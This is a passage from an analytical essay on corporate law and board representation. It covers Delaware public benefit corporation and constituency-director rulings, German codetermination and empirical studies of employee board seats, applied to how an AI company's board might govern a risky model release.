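The stockholders argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected this because they had not put it in their complaint and had no specific facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have asked to inspect MPower's records under section 220 of the corporation law before suing, but had not.

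His reading of the last condition makes the safe harbour wider than the wording suggests. A sensible person might refuse to approve the release of a dangerous model, but a release that brings in substantial revenue is not waste, because the company gets something for it. On this reading, a stockholder who challenges the release would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

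In a footnote, Cook discussed section 365(c), which protects directors only when there is no conflict of interest. The statute does not specify whether a conflict matters if the conflicted director took no part in the decision. Even if such a conflict matters, he wrote, Tilden Park's choice of two directors did not by itself give them one, and the complaint did not allege that either worked for Tilden Park or had a financial interest in it. A director chosen by a safety trust could also argue that being chosen by the trust does not by itself create a conflict.

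The claim against the funds failed too. Section 365(b) treats protected directors as having fulfilled their duties, so there was no breach to abet. An ordinary charter waiver only spares directors from paying damages, so a third party who helped them breach their duties may still be liable. Cook dismissed both remaining claims with prejudice, which bars the stockholders from bringing them again. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that section 365(b) does not cover any duties the funds may have owed as controlling stockholders, an issue the opinion did not address.

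### What Alexander and his co-authors expected

Before the ruling, lawyers relied on predictions such as those in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014). The paper describes a hypothetical PBC, Praise Video, which makes religious films and games and whose charter commits it to Mennonite values. One bidder offers $50 a share and plans to sell combat games. Another, set up by one of Praise Video's directors, offers $41 and says it will respect those values. The board takes the lower bid, which costs stockholders about $9 million.

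In a 2014 article, Alexander and colleagues expected courts to let a PBC board consider its purpose in a sale, as Cook later did. They thought judges could hardly second-guess how much money directors gave up for that purpose. They suggested that courts might still apply enhanced scrutiny to the total value a board obtained, but would review its division between stockholders and the public under the lenient standard of section 365(b). Cook cited this passage but outlined a different test. If a later judge adopts it, courts will review how directors balanced stockholders' interests against the public purpose.

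Another question in the article is whether the favoured buyer had made an enforceable commitment to the purpose. Neither of Praise Video's bidders would agree to keep the public benefit in the charter, so the board was giving up $9 a share for little more than an expectation that the buyer would pursue it. The question hardly came up in *Drakes Landing*, where Cook's opinion records no promise by the funds to keep lending to students. After conversion, the funds would have enough votes to end MPower's PBC status, unless its charter required a larger vote than the statute does.

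### Neglect of the public benefit

No Delaware court has decided whether a board can be held accountable for ignoring its public benefit. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. But he said that, for the purpose of charter waivers, section 365(c) rules out a finding of bad faith where directors have no conflict of interest. Damages would therefore be unlikely even if directors never discussed the public.

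His requirement that a claim address all three interests could also make it harder for safety-minded stockholders to sue. Suppose a PBC's directors spend weeks with bankers studying the price of a deal and never open the testers' report. Taken literally, the requirement would defeat a suit over the unread report, because the directors were well informed about one of the three interests. That would severely weaken the balancing duty, so a judge would probably decline to apply the requirement literally. Until one does, directors can cite it in their defence.

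The ruling gives little guidance on what evidence of balancing a court will want. The law firm Cooley points out that MPower won because the stockholders had not pleaded a failure to balance, not because its records showed that the committee had balanced the interests. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record their consideration of each interest in minutes and board papers. Gibson Dunn gives similar advice, but stresses that Cook did not require such minutes and that the quality of the discussion will matter more than a formal mention of each interest.

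Directors can easily write in the minutes that they considered safety, but that record proves little. An AI company's board would have stronger evidence if its papers included the testers' findings, an estimate of what a delay would cost, and the reasons for choosing one course over another. Stockholders who inspect the company's records before suing could see whether such papers exist.

The ruling may not last in its present form. It comes from a trial court that had heard no evidence, and the stockholders' lawyers had made several damaging concessions. The Delaware Supreme Court may disagree, or a judge may have to answer the questions Cook left open if stockholders file a better-prepared complaint.

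### A high bid from a careless buyer

In an article carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain why a company might want PBC status. He argued that if Musk had offered far more than Twitter's advisers said the company was worth, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing him because they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. An ordinary board can still reject an offer it honestly considers too low, as Airgas's directors did, but Twitter's directors could not have relied on that reason in Gadinis's example, given their advisers' valuation.

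The same problem could arise at an AI company. In a hypothetical case, the company has 1 billion shares trading at $100 each, and its advisers value them at no more than $120. One bidder offers $140 per share, but the directors have evidence that it releases models without testing them properly. A second bidder, with a good safety record, offers $125. Both offers are in cash, with financing in place.

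| Decision | Ordinary board | PBC board |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bids | Needs a reason tied to stockholders' returns | Can also cite the danger to the public |
| Sell at $125 to the careful bidder | Breaches the Revlon duty | Can do so if informed and disinterested |
| Sell at $140 to the careless bidder | Must do so once it decides to sell | Can do so if informed and disinterested |

The usual business case for safety is that an accident would hurt stockholders. That argument fails in a cash sale, because the stockholders will no longer own the company when any accident happens. The PBC board does not need the argument, and can record that it is giving up $15 billion, about 11% of the higher bid, to keep the models away from a careless owner.

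A 2025 change to Delaware law may have narrowed this difference. Greco and Guarnera explain that, under the amended section 144 of the corporation law, approval by disinterested directors who act in good faith and without gross negligence can protect a sale at an ordinary company too. This could help a board that ran a poor auction, but probably not one that openly took $125 for the public's sake, because knowingly putting others ahead of stockholders is hard to reconcile with good faith in an ordinary company.

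PBC directors are equally free to accept the careless bidder's $140 a share. A director with a million shares would receive $15 million more from that bidder and could still count as disinterested. *Drakes Landing* protects a PBC board that puts safety first, but it does not help a stockholder force the board to do so.

Stockholders could also overrule the board. If the $125 deal is a merger, they can vote it down, and the other bidder can offer them $140 directly. The directors might block that offer with a poison pill, but the stockholders could then replace them.

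The board of Praise Video tried to steer the stockholders' vote. It gave the $41 bidder an option to buy a division worth $30 million for $18 million if stockholders rejected the merger and someone else acquired the company. The option would have cost a rival about $12 a share, making the $50 bid worth less than the $41 bid the board had chosen. Alexander and colleagues left open whether section 365(b) would protect such an option, a question Cook did not have to consider. They wrote that the option appears to involve the balancing duty, but that one could argue the statute was not meant to give boards more influence over matters that stockholders decide, such as votes on mergers.

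Even a sale to the careful bidder would protect safety only while the buyer kept its promises. Once the buyer owned all the shares, no other stockholder would be left to enforce the balancing duty. Alexander and colleagues illustrate the risk with a pet-food company whose founders accept 20% less than the market price because the buyer agrees to preserve the company's mission of feeding shelter animals. Another firm then takes over the buyer and cuts donations of the company's own food from about a third of production to 5%. The founders have a weak claim because their contract did not specify a donation amount.

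The article recommends precise promises, advance agreement that a court may order the buyer to keep them, and a right for the intended beneficiaries to sue. An AI company's board could require the buyer to have a named outside laboratory test every major model before release, and give that laboratory the right to sue if the buyer refuses. Buyers tend to resist terms this specific, so the board might have to accept less than $125 to get them.

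## Directors chosen by one group of investors: Guilbeau v. Footprint

A group that doubts a company's promises can ask for a seat on its board. Large investors in private companies routinely do this, and founders could use the same methods to give a safety foundation a seat.

### A seat in the charter or in a contract

Section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter create a class of stock whose holders elect their own directors, and give some directors more votes than others. Suppose an AI company has seven directors, and a safety foundation elects one through a single special share. If the charter gives that director seven votes and the others one each, she can pass any ordinary decision seven to six, even if the other six all oppose it.

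Only the class that elected such a director can remove her without cause, and a charter amendment that took away the class's special rights would generally need the class's approval. Mergers are the main gap in this protection. *Opinion Addressing Rule 12(b)(6) Motions to Dismiss* (Laster, 2026), the first of two rulings in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, cites a line of Delaware decisions under which a merger can extinguish a class's protections unless they expressly cover mergers.

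The seat can also come from a contract in which stockholders promise to vote for one another's candidates. According to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026), a 2024 amendment to the corporation law expressly lets companies sign governance contracts with their stockholders, as long as the terms do not conflict with the charter or Delaware law. A contract is easier to arrange than a special class of stock, but the parties may be able to amend it, so a group that relies on one needs to know whose consent an amendment requires.

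### How Footprint's early investors lost their seat

Footprint, a Delaware company based in Phoenix, develops biodegradable food packaging. In 2019 and early 2020, about eighty friends-and-family investors bought its Class A preferred stock at $25,000 a share, in a round that raised about $90 million. Preferred stock carries contractual rights that common stock lacks. If someone bought Footprint or it closed down, the Class A holders would receive 1.4 times their investment before other stockholders received anything.

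They could also choose one director, and chose Brian Krzanich, a former chief executive of Intel. The company could not change the Class A rights, or issue stock ranking equal to or above Class A, without approval from a board majority that included him.

In November 2020, three investment funds (Cleveland, Olympus and Movendo) bought $150 million of Class A stock, and each gained its own board seat. From September 2021, the company amended the contract five times without telling the early investors. Three of the amendments allowed new classes of stock that ranked ahead of theirs.

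A planned merger that valued Footprint at about $2.4 billion collapsed in December 2022, and the company needed cash. In April 2023 its board approved a $500 million investment in new Class F stock, and the three funds supplied 90% of the money. The deal valued the existing company at $500 million, half the valuation used for two emergency loans that January. The funds also swapped their Class A stock for a version that converted into about 1.71 times as much common stock. Lawyers call such a deal a cram-down because existing investors must either put in more money or accept much worse terms.

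By the company's own figures, in a sale at $1.2 billion every other class would recover its investment, while the Class A holders would get back 4% of theirs. An investor who had paid $25,000 for a share would receive $1,000 instead of the $35,000 promised in the original terms. The new contract also abolished the Class A seat.

Krzanich had served on the three-person committee that recommended the deal, and the early investors alleged that he voted for it. They sued him, eight other directors, the funds and the company.

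### Why the Class A director owed Class A nothing extra

The contract gave the Class A holders a director but did not state his duties. The investors asked the court to read into it an unwritten promise that he would act in their best interests and vote against anything that harmed them. They argued that it would be absurd to think he would do anything else.

On 30 April 2026, Laster dismissed this claim. A court can supply a missing term only where a contract has a gap, and he found no gap because Delaware law already defines every director's duties. Directors serve the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, which means "the undifferentiated equity as a collective, without regard to any special rights". A director chosen by one class owes the same duty, and she breaches her duty of loyalty if she puts the investor that appointed her ahead of the company.

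The ruling uses "constituency director" more narrowly than usual, to mean a director who must serve the group that chose her. Laster wrote that Delaware law does not generally recognise such directors. It does recognise directors whom a particular group has the right to choose, and Footprint's board had many of them.

He also doubted that the parties would have accepted the promise if someone had proposed it when they signed. It would have bound Krzanich by contract to serve Class A and by fiduciary duty to serve everyone, and he could not have done both when their interests diverged. Laster compared this with *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors had signed a merger agreement without reserving a right to accept a better offer. Their duty to stockholders did not release the company from the contract, so their two obligations could conflict.

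The investors also argued that the contract implicitly guaranteed them a permanent seat. This argument failed because the contract allowed amendments and did not protect the seat from them.

Two other investors came out of the financing much better, because they could block it themselves. ZenCap, an early backer, got $10 million for some of its shares and better terms on the rest. Footprint agreed to pay the Koch family $35 million for its shares, but the company's lenders objected, so Cleveland bought the shares instead. The Class A holders' veto depended on Krzanich's vote, and he had to cast that vote for the benefit of all stockholders.

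A stockholder that does not control a company owes it no fiduciary duties, so it can usually refuse consent for its own reasons. Mayer Brown advises investors that holding a veto directly is now typically better than giving it to a director. A safety foundation could follow this advice by bargaining for a right to block the release of any model that failed specified tests. It would not have to show that blocking the release was good for stockholders. It could not use the veto maliciously, for a purpose unrelated to the contract, but stopping a model that failed its tests would be the purpose the parties had agreed on.

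### When a director also works for the investor

The early investors had more success when they relied on the duty that directors owe to everyone. In a second ruling, on 11 May, Laster (2026), in *Opinion Addressing Rule 12(b)(6) Motions to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims*, let their claims proceed against five of the nine directors they had sued:

| Director | Chosen by | Tie to the financing | Claim |
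|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Cleveland | Cleveland's chief executive | Proceeds |
| Bettegowda | Olympus | Olympus's managing partner | Proceeds |
| Kirsten | Movendo | A director of Movendo | Proceeds |
| Easler | ZenCap | Founder of the firm controlling ZenCap | Proceeds |
| Chung | ZenCap | Footprint's chief technology officer | Proceeds |
| Daly | ZenCap | None established | Dismissed |
| Krzanich | Class A holders | None established | Dismissed |
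| Brun | Board and common stockholders | None established | Dismissed |
| Sferruzza | Board and common stockholders | None established | Dismissed |

ZenCap chose three of these directors, but the claim against Daly failed while the claims against Easler and Chung went ahead. As in *Drakes Landing*, an investor's choice of a director did not by itself create a conflict. Easler also owed duties to a firm that stood to gain from the deal, and Delaware law does not excuse such divided loyalties.

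Chung owed no duties to any of the funds, but Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026) points out that his job depended on the deal. He was the fifth conflicted director on a board of ten (the tenth, a former chief executive, was not a defendant). This left the board without an independent majority, so the defendants will have to prove that the financing was entirely fair.

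Judges count votes rather than people when deciding whether a majority was independent, because section 141(d) allows directors to have unequal voting power. The foundation's director at the AI company, who has seven votes, could therefore form an independent majority by herself, even if all six of her colleagues had a conflict.

Laster found good grounds to suspect unfairness at Footprint. The price was half the recent valuation, and the papers sent to stockholders left out the payments to ZenCap and the Koch family, as well as two competing offers. Other investors could buy only the last 10% of the new stock, had three weeks to decide, and had to pay before they could examine the company's records. Laster also let a claim proceed against the funds for aiding the directors' alleged breaches. He was ruling on the complaint alone, so none of these allegations is proven.

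Krzanich and the three other directors without an established conflict left the case because of the waiver in Footprint's charter, which protects directors from damages for carelessness. The investors had no facts suggesting that the four had acted disloyally or in bad faith.

### Trados: an unfair process and no damages

Laster had examined a board dominated by investors' candidates before, in *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013). Trados made translation software, and venture capital funds held most of its preferred stock. In 2005 its board sold the company to SDL, a British firm, for $60 million. The money went to two groups:

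- **Executives** received $7.8 million under a bonus plan that the board had set up to encourage them to pursue a sale.
- **Preferred stockholders** received the remaining $52.2 million, although their contract entitled them to $57.9 million.

The common stockholders got nothing, and one of them sued. Without the bonus plan, the preferred stockholders would have collected their full $57.9 million and the common stockholders would have shared $2.1 million.

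Most of the directors had a conflict of interest through the funds or the bonus plan, so they had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. The process was unfair. The funds' directors wanted to get out of the investment, and the board never seriously considered the common stockholders as a separate group. It had no independent committee and did not make the sale conditional on the common stockholders' approval.

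The directors won because the price was fair. Under the fairness test, stockholders must receive at least the equivalent of what they had before, and Laster found that the common stock had been worth nothing. The amount owed to the preferred stockholders grew by 8% a year, and Trados had no realistic prospect of growing fast enough to leave anything for the common stockholders. The sale was therefore fair to them even though they received nothing.

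*Trados* and *Guilbeau* apply the same duty to different kinds of investor. The Trados directors could not favour the preferred holders who had appointed them, and Krzanich could not be made to favour the investors who had appointed him. But *Trados* also shows that directors who neglect this duty may not have to pay compensation, because a court looks for financial harm to stockholders. For example, a board that ignored a safety report but sold the company at a full price would not have harmed stockholders financially.

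### What the group can learn from its director

A constituency director has the same powers as the other directors. The most useful of these may be access to company information. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a dispute at a hotel company, Laster described a director's right to that information as essentially unlimited. The foundation's director could read the testers' report, question the people who wrote it, vote against releasing the model and have her reasons recorded in the minutes.

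Under *Kalisman*, a board can withhold legally privileged information from a director in three situations. The first is when the director agreed to limits in advance. The second is when the board has openly appointed a special committee, which can take its own legal advice. The third is when the director and the company are already so clearly opposed that she cannot reasonably expect the board's lawyers to represent her too. If the company were negotiating with the foundation over its veto, the board could set up a committee for the talks and keep the committee's legal advice from the foundation's director. It could not withhold the testers' report just because she was likely to oppose the release.

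She may also be able to share what she learns with the foundation. Under *Kalisman*, a stockholder is generally presumed to be entitled to the same information as a director whom everyone understands to be its representative. A written agreement is safer than relying on this presumption, and it could specify who at the foundation may see the company's secrets and what they may do with them. Her duty of loyalty would still bar her from sharing information in a way that harmed the company.

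*Zync v. Porsche*, decided in May 2026, shows how a director can go too far in serving the investor that appointed him. As Mayer Brown summarises the complaint, an investor put one of its employees on a company's three-person board. The employee refused to act on urgently needed financing without the investor's approval, and he gave the investor confidential information about the investor's competitors. The company ran out of money and shut down. It suspected that the investor had wanted to keep the company's product away from those competitors. Laster allowed claims against both the director and the investor to proceed, although their contract said that the investor was not responsible for what its director did. He noted that such a clause might be void.

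A safety foundation would run a similar risk if it told its director to deprive an ordinary company of money until the company stopped training a model. Its motive would be better than the one alleged against the investor in *Zync*, but the foundation would still be telling the director to harm the company she was supposed to serve.

Directors may consult the people who appointed them. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the chief executive of a family-owned supermarket business was at odds with his sisters, who over several years had appointed three outside directors to the five-person board. He had once arranged an employee walkout and a customer boycott to keep control, and when the three directors thought he was about to do it again, they removed him. He argued that they were working for his sisters. After a trial, Laster ruled for the directors.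 Some had consulted the sisters and taken account of their concerns, but the directors had also tried hard to work with the chief executive and had acted for what they believed was the good of the company.

The foundation's director can therefore discuss a model with the foundation before she votes, and she may end up sharing its view. She should be able to explain why she thought her vote was right for the company, and her explanation will be more convincing if she has sometimes disagreed with the foundation.

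### How the 2025 changes protect designated directors

The 2025 changes to section 144 can protect a sale that disinterested directors approve, and they also cover other deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest. They did not govern *Guilbeau* because they exclude lawsuits that were pending on 17 February 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc* (2026) notes that the changes now squarely cover this kind of financing.

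The new rules would have made the early investors' case harder. Under the old law, independent directors had to make up a majority of Footprint's whole board, which meant six out of ten. Under section 144, a majority of the disinterested directors can now be enough, so the votes of three of the five disinterested directors might have protected the deal. Conflicted directors can also seek protection through an informed and uncoerced vote of the disinterested stockholders, or by proving the deal was fair.

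Other changes help directors who owe their seats to an investor:

- **Appointment.** The section now states that being chosen by someone with an interest in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that a director has a conflict.
- **Listed companies.** If a director counts as independent under stock exchange rules, the law presumes that she has no conflict. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

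These protections do not cover an investor that helps a director breach her duties. According to Mayer Brown, the section expressly preserves claims against such an investor, so the funds in a case like *Guilbeau* could still face one if the directors had breached their duties.

Section 144 also defines who controls a company. Influence over management no longer makes an investor a controller if it has less than a third of the votes, so Cleveland, with 26.4%, would not be one. But a stockholder that can choose a majority of the board is a controller, whatever its financial stake. Courts could apply their strictest review to dealings between the company and a foundation or trust with that power, such as Anthropic's trust, unless the dealings met the section's conditions.

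### Should a director serve the group that chose her?

Law professor Simone Sepe argues in *Intruders in the Boardroom* (2013) that the duty of undivided loyalty to common stockholders is outdated. Modern companies raise money from many kinds of investor, and the board's decisions can cause any of them to lose it. If directors must favour common stockholders, the others will demand better terms or invest less. Sepe would keep undivided loyalty as the default but let the parties opt out by appointing directors who may act "to the exclusive benefit of their sponsors" (quoted by Laster).

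In a hypothetical example, a company owes its preferred stockholders $58 million, and a buyer offers $60 million for the whole business, which would leave $2 million for the common stockholders. If the company waits, it has an equal chance of being worth $100 million or $10 million, an average of $55 million, which is $5 million less than the offer. But the common stockholders would then have an equal chance of receiving $42 million or nothing, an average of $21 million, so directors loyal only to them would refuse the offer.

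Directors loyal only to the preferred stockholders can do just as badly. Suppose the offer is $58 million, and waiting is equally likely to bring $100 million or $40 million, an average of $70 million. The preferred stockholders would get $58 million from a sale but an average of $49 million from waiting. Their directors would sell, and the investors as a group would be $12 million worse off on average. Sepe's proposal would protect whichever group had enough seats, and the other groups would have to bargain for seats or protections of their own.

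Martin Gelter and Geneviève Helleringer raise a broader objection in *Lift Not the Painted Veil!* (2015). Corporate law requires all directors to pursue the company's interests, yet it also lets different groups choose them, from venture capital funds to employees in Germany. Groups fight for these seats because they expect their directors to look after them, and a uniform duty obscures that expectation without removing it. On this view, the Class A holders had an ordinary understanding of what a board seat was for, but the law did not recognize it.

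This objection describes boards accurately, but it does not show that each director should have a separate duty. When directors share a duty, they can argue about the same question, and judges can apply the same standard to all of them. If directors were allowed to answer only to their sponsors, the director in *Zync* could have defended depriving the company of money as loyalty to his employer, and no one on the board would have had to consider the company as a whole.

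A single duty also allows more disagreement among directors than its critics imply. E. Norman Veasey, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Christine Di Guglielmo concluded in a 2008 article that the existing rules were flexible enough for directors with different sponsors. The foundation's director may notice a danger others have missed and honestly believe that avoiding it is best for the company. If a group wants protection even when that protection is bad for the company, a veto of its own provides it openly, and the other parties can negotiate a price for the veto.

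Separate duties could also weaken safety. Suppose the AI company's board has two directors chosen by the foundation and five chosen by investors, with one vote each. Under Sepe's proposal, the foundation's directors could vote for safety without having to justify it to stockholders, but the investors' directors could vote just as freely for their sponsors' returns and would outvote them five to two. If the company were a PBC, the proposal would also release the investors' directors from their duty to weigh the public's interests.

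## Employee directors in Germany

German law lets employees elect up to half the members of a large company's board but holds every member to the same duty. This system, called *Mitbestimmung* or codetermination, is one of the largest and longest-running tests of board seats for people other than investors. It began in the coal and steel industries of the Ruhr in 1947. British officials there favoured giving workers and shareholders equal numbers of seats, which employers opposed, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Co-determination Law* (1951). West Germany's parliament kept equal numbers for coal and steel in 1951 and gave employees a third of the seats in many other companies in 1952. In 1976 it raised their share to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but gave shareholders a way to break ties.

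### Two boards and a casting vote

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business from day to day. The supervisory board appoints, monitors, pays and dismisses the executives, and many companies' charters require its approval for large investments. Employees elect members of only the supervisory board.

The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, 2004) covers the companies in the first row below. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976, translated in Gesetze im Internet) covers the others.

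| Usual number of employees | Supervisory board seats | Employee members |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 2,000 | Varies | One-third |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 12 | 6, including 2 from trade unions |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 16 | 8, including 2 from trade unions |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 10, including 3 from trade unions |

In companies with up to 8,000 employees, the staff normally elect the employee members directly by secret ballot. In larger companies they elect delegates, about one for every 90 voters at each site, who then choose the members. Unions nominate the candidates for the union seats, and the same voters elect them. One employee member must come from the senior managerial staff. The delegates or employees can remove a member early with three-quarters of the votes cast, and shareholders have no say.

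An employee member who leaves the company also loses her seat, which would give managers a reason to dismiss a troublesome member. The 1976 statute therefore bars the company from disadvantaging employee members, in their careers or otherwise, because of their board work.

The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If nobody gets that many votes, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the employees' members choose the vice-chair. Shareholders can therefore always get their choice of chair, who decides the outcome when the two sides disagree.

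Suppose the AI company with the unreleased model is German, has 25,000 employees, and needs its supervisory board's approval for every major release. The ten employee members want to wait, and the ten shareholder members want to release:

1. **First vote.** The result is 10 to 10. Approval requires a majority of the votes cast, so the proposal fails.
2. **Second vote.** The result is 10 to 10 again. The chair now has a second vote and uses it for the release, which passes by 11 to 10.

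If one shareholder member had shared the employees' doubts, the first vote would have gone 11 to 9 against the release, and the chair would not have been able to use the extra vote. On a 12-seat board with one-third representation, the four employee members would need to win over three of the eight shareholder members to form a majority.

Employee members have somewhat more influence over who runs the company. This 20-seat board initially needs 14 votes to appoint an executive, so shareholders need at least four employee members to agree. If the vote fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate, and 11 votes are then enough. If that vote also fails, the chair gets a casting vote. A united shareholder side can therefore still appoint its candidate without employee support, but only after a month of negotiation.

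Open confrontations seem to be rare. Accounts suggest that supervisory boards often decide unanimously, so employee members may have most of their influence before a vote, when executives are working out what the board will accept.

### The interest of the company

An employee member has the same rights and obligations as a shareholder member. She owes her duty to the company, not to the people who elected her, which resembles the single duty under Delaware law.

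German and Delaware law differ over what a director's duty protects. German board members must serve the interest of the company, which German lawyers generally take to include the interests of its workforce and the wider public as well as its shareholders. Under Germany's corporate governance code, a set of recommendations for listed companies, both boards should also take account of all these groups. A German board member who opposes closing a factory can therefore cite the lost jobs as a reason in itself, but she could not vote to keep it open just because her voters worked there if that would bankrupt the company. A director of an ordinary Delaware company would have to explain how keeping the factory open helped stockholders.

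This makes the German duty closer to a public benefit corporation's balancing duty than to Delaware's default duty. It also applies to the members who represent shareholders, so one who joined the employee members in delaying the model could openly give the danger to the public as her reason.

Gelter and Helleringer criticise uniform duties for directors chosen by different groups, and argue that such duties survive only because their purpose is vague. The law mostly sets out what directors must not do, such as enrich themselves, and leaves the board to work out the company's aims through discussion. If this argument is right, the number of seats each group holds may matter more than the wording of the duty.

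Both German statutes exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims, as well as media companies. Employees may want something different from what the founders intended, and the exemption stops their votes from altering such an organisation's purpose. An AI company that sold its models commercially would probably not qualify.

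### What happened when employees lost the right to seats

Economists have had trouble measuring the effects of employee seats, because the companies that have them tend to be larger and older than those that don't. A political compromise in 1994 made a much fairer comparison possible. Until then, even German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give employees a third of the supervisory board's seats, unless one family owned the company. The government wanted to abolish this rule for small companies, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed to abolish it for companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994 and to keep it permanently for older ones.

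Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared stock corporations formed in the two years before the reform with those formed in the two years after. As a further check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The reform reduced employees' share of board seats, which among small listed companies was 29.9% in the older group and 3.0% in the younger one. The researchers found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to escape the rule.

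The results contradicted a well-known prediction. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had argued that workers with power over a company would consume its assets, leaving it unable to raise capital. Investors who expected workers to take a large share of future returns would also put in less money to begin with, a difficulty that economists call the hold-up problem. Jäger and colleagues found something quite different:

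- **Wages.** The researchers estimated how much each company paid compared with what the same workers would earn elsewhere. Employee seats raised this premium by between 0.4% and 2.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main comparisons ruled out an increase of more than about 4%, whereas union members in the United States typically earn 10% to 20% more than other workers.
- **Investment.** Companies with employee seats had between 56% and 80% more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings and equipment. These estimates are very imprecise, but they make a large fall in investment unlikely.
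- **Profits.** Profitability did not measurably change. The data did not include dividends, so the researchers could not exclude the possibility that managers had expanded the company at shareholders' expense.
- **Employee turnover.** About 9.5% of full-time workers left the younger companies each year, and the rate at the older ones was almost the same.

Most of these companies were small. Fewer than 7% of the younger ones ever reached 500 employees, so the study provides little evidence about a company with a 20-seat board. Economists have examined larger companies by comparing those just below and just above 2,000 employees, the point at which employees' share of board seats rises from a third to a half. One such study, by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, found no significant effect on average wages.

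The main hint that stronger rights might do more comes from Jan Svejnar's older study of the coal and steel industries, where employees hold half the seats and shareholders lack the advantage the 1976 act gives them. Svejnar estimated that equal representation raised wages there by 6%. He had only industry-wide averages, so other changes in those industries after 1951 could have affected the result.

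### Finland and Norway

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. In companies with at least 150 employees, workers and managers negotiate a form of representation, most often an advisory council. If they cannot agree, workers may take a fifth of the seats on whichever board or management body the company chooses. Their representatives have no say over wages, strikes, or the appointment and pay of managers.

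*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the 150-employee threshold before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7%. The pay premium rose by 1.6%, though this estimate was of borderline statistical significance. Profit margins did not change, and capital per worker did not fall. Employees were no less likely to quit for another job, but the share who lost their jobs involuntarily each year fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect on layoffs might be smaller in normal years.

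The Finnish representatives described their role as improving communication rather than making decisions. The results may have occurred because managers learned about problems sooner, and because workers accepted alternatives to layoffs once they had seen the company's figures. An AI company could benefit similarly if engineers told the board about a failed safety test that executives had played down.

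Norwegian employees elect directors to the company's only board, an arrangement closer to the American one. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used records for 2004 to 2014 and found that workers who moved into companies with employee directors gained 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved between companies without them. Pay was also steadier in companies with employee directors. When the value a company produced fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% in those companies and by 0.9% in the others.

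The directors do not appear to have caused these differences. Companies with employee directors were larger and more unionised, and once Blandhol and colleagues allowed for that, the advantages disappeared. Wages did not jump at the number of employees where workers gain the legal right to seats, although the share of companies with employee directors did. Few if any measures of company performance changed when a company adopted employee directors.

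### Why the effects were small

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, offer three explanations. First, employees almost always hold a minority of seats or lose ties, so shareholders can outvote them. Second, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. Third, other institutions, such as unions that negotiate wages for a whole industry, already deal with many of the problems that employee directors might address.

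The evidence on the third explanation is mixed. Jäger and colleagues found that employee seats had no measurable effect on wages even in German industries where industry-wide or company agreements covered fewer workers. Cooperative labour relations do not seem necessary for the results. In 2015, France, where unions and employers are often hostile to each other, extended employee seats to companies with at least 1,000 employees. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found that fewer workers left or lost their jobs afterwards, with no sign of harm to company performance and no general effect on wages.

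The first explanation creates problems for both sides of the argument. Supporters can fairly say that employee seats did not drive away investment, but Jensen and Meckling were worried about workers having real control, which these laws seldom give them. A company that gave employees a majority might still have trouble raising money. Critics on the left have long complained that the seats carry too little power. Germany's Social Democrats and largest unions opposed the one-third rule in the 1950s because they thought it favoured shareholders too much.

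Jäger and Schoefer also report a study of ten major reforms in European countries between 1960 and 2019. It found no significant effect on national wage growth, productivity growth or economic growth, but its margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate positive or negative effect.

### The Accountable Capitalism Act

In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in 2018. The bill would have required companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to let employees elect at least 40% of the board. It would also have required every director to consider the interests of everyone the company affected, much as a PBC's directors do.

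Each half of the proposal would have made up for a weakness in the other. On a ten-member board, four employee directors who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have needed two of the six stockholder directors to vote with them. The broader duty would have let those two justify their votes by the risk to the public, though stockholders could still have replaced them at the next election.

The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2019. The idea came up again in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, but federal law still does not require companies to give employees board seats or to consider everyone they affect.

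### Seats for people outside the company

No country has run a comparable test of board seats for members of the public whom a company puts at risk. The European studies weaken the objection that investors would refuse to fund such a company, since investors kept funding companies where employees held a minority of seats. But employees usually gain when their company grows. A Siemens employee representative quoted by Jäger and colleagues said codetermination aims to safeguard the company over the long term through investment and innovation. Directors representing the public might sometimes want the company to stop growing, and investors could react very differently to them.

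These studies also did not measure harm to outsiders. They measured wages, assets, profits and jobs, and a company can do well on all four while exposing the public to serious danger.

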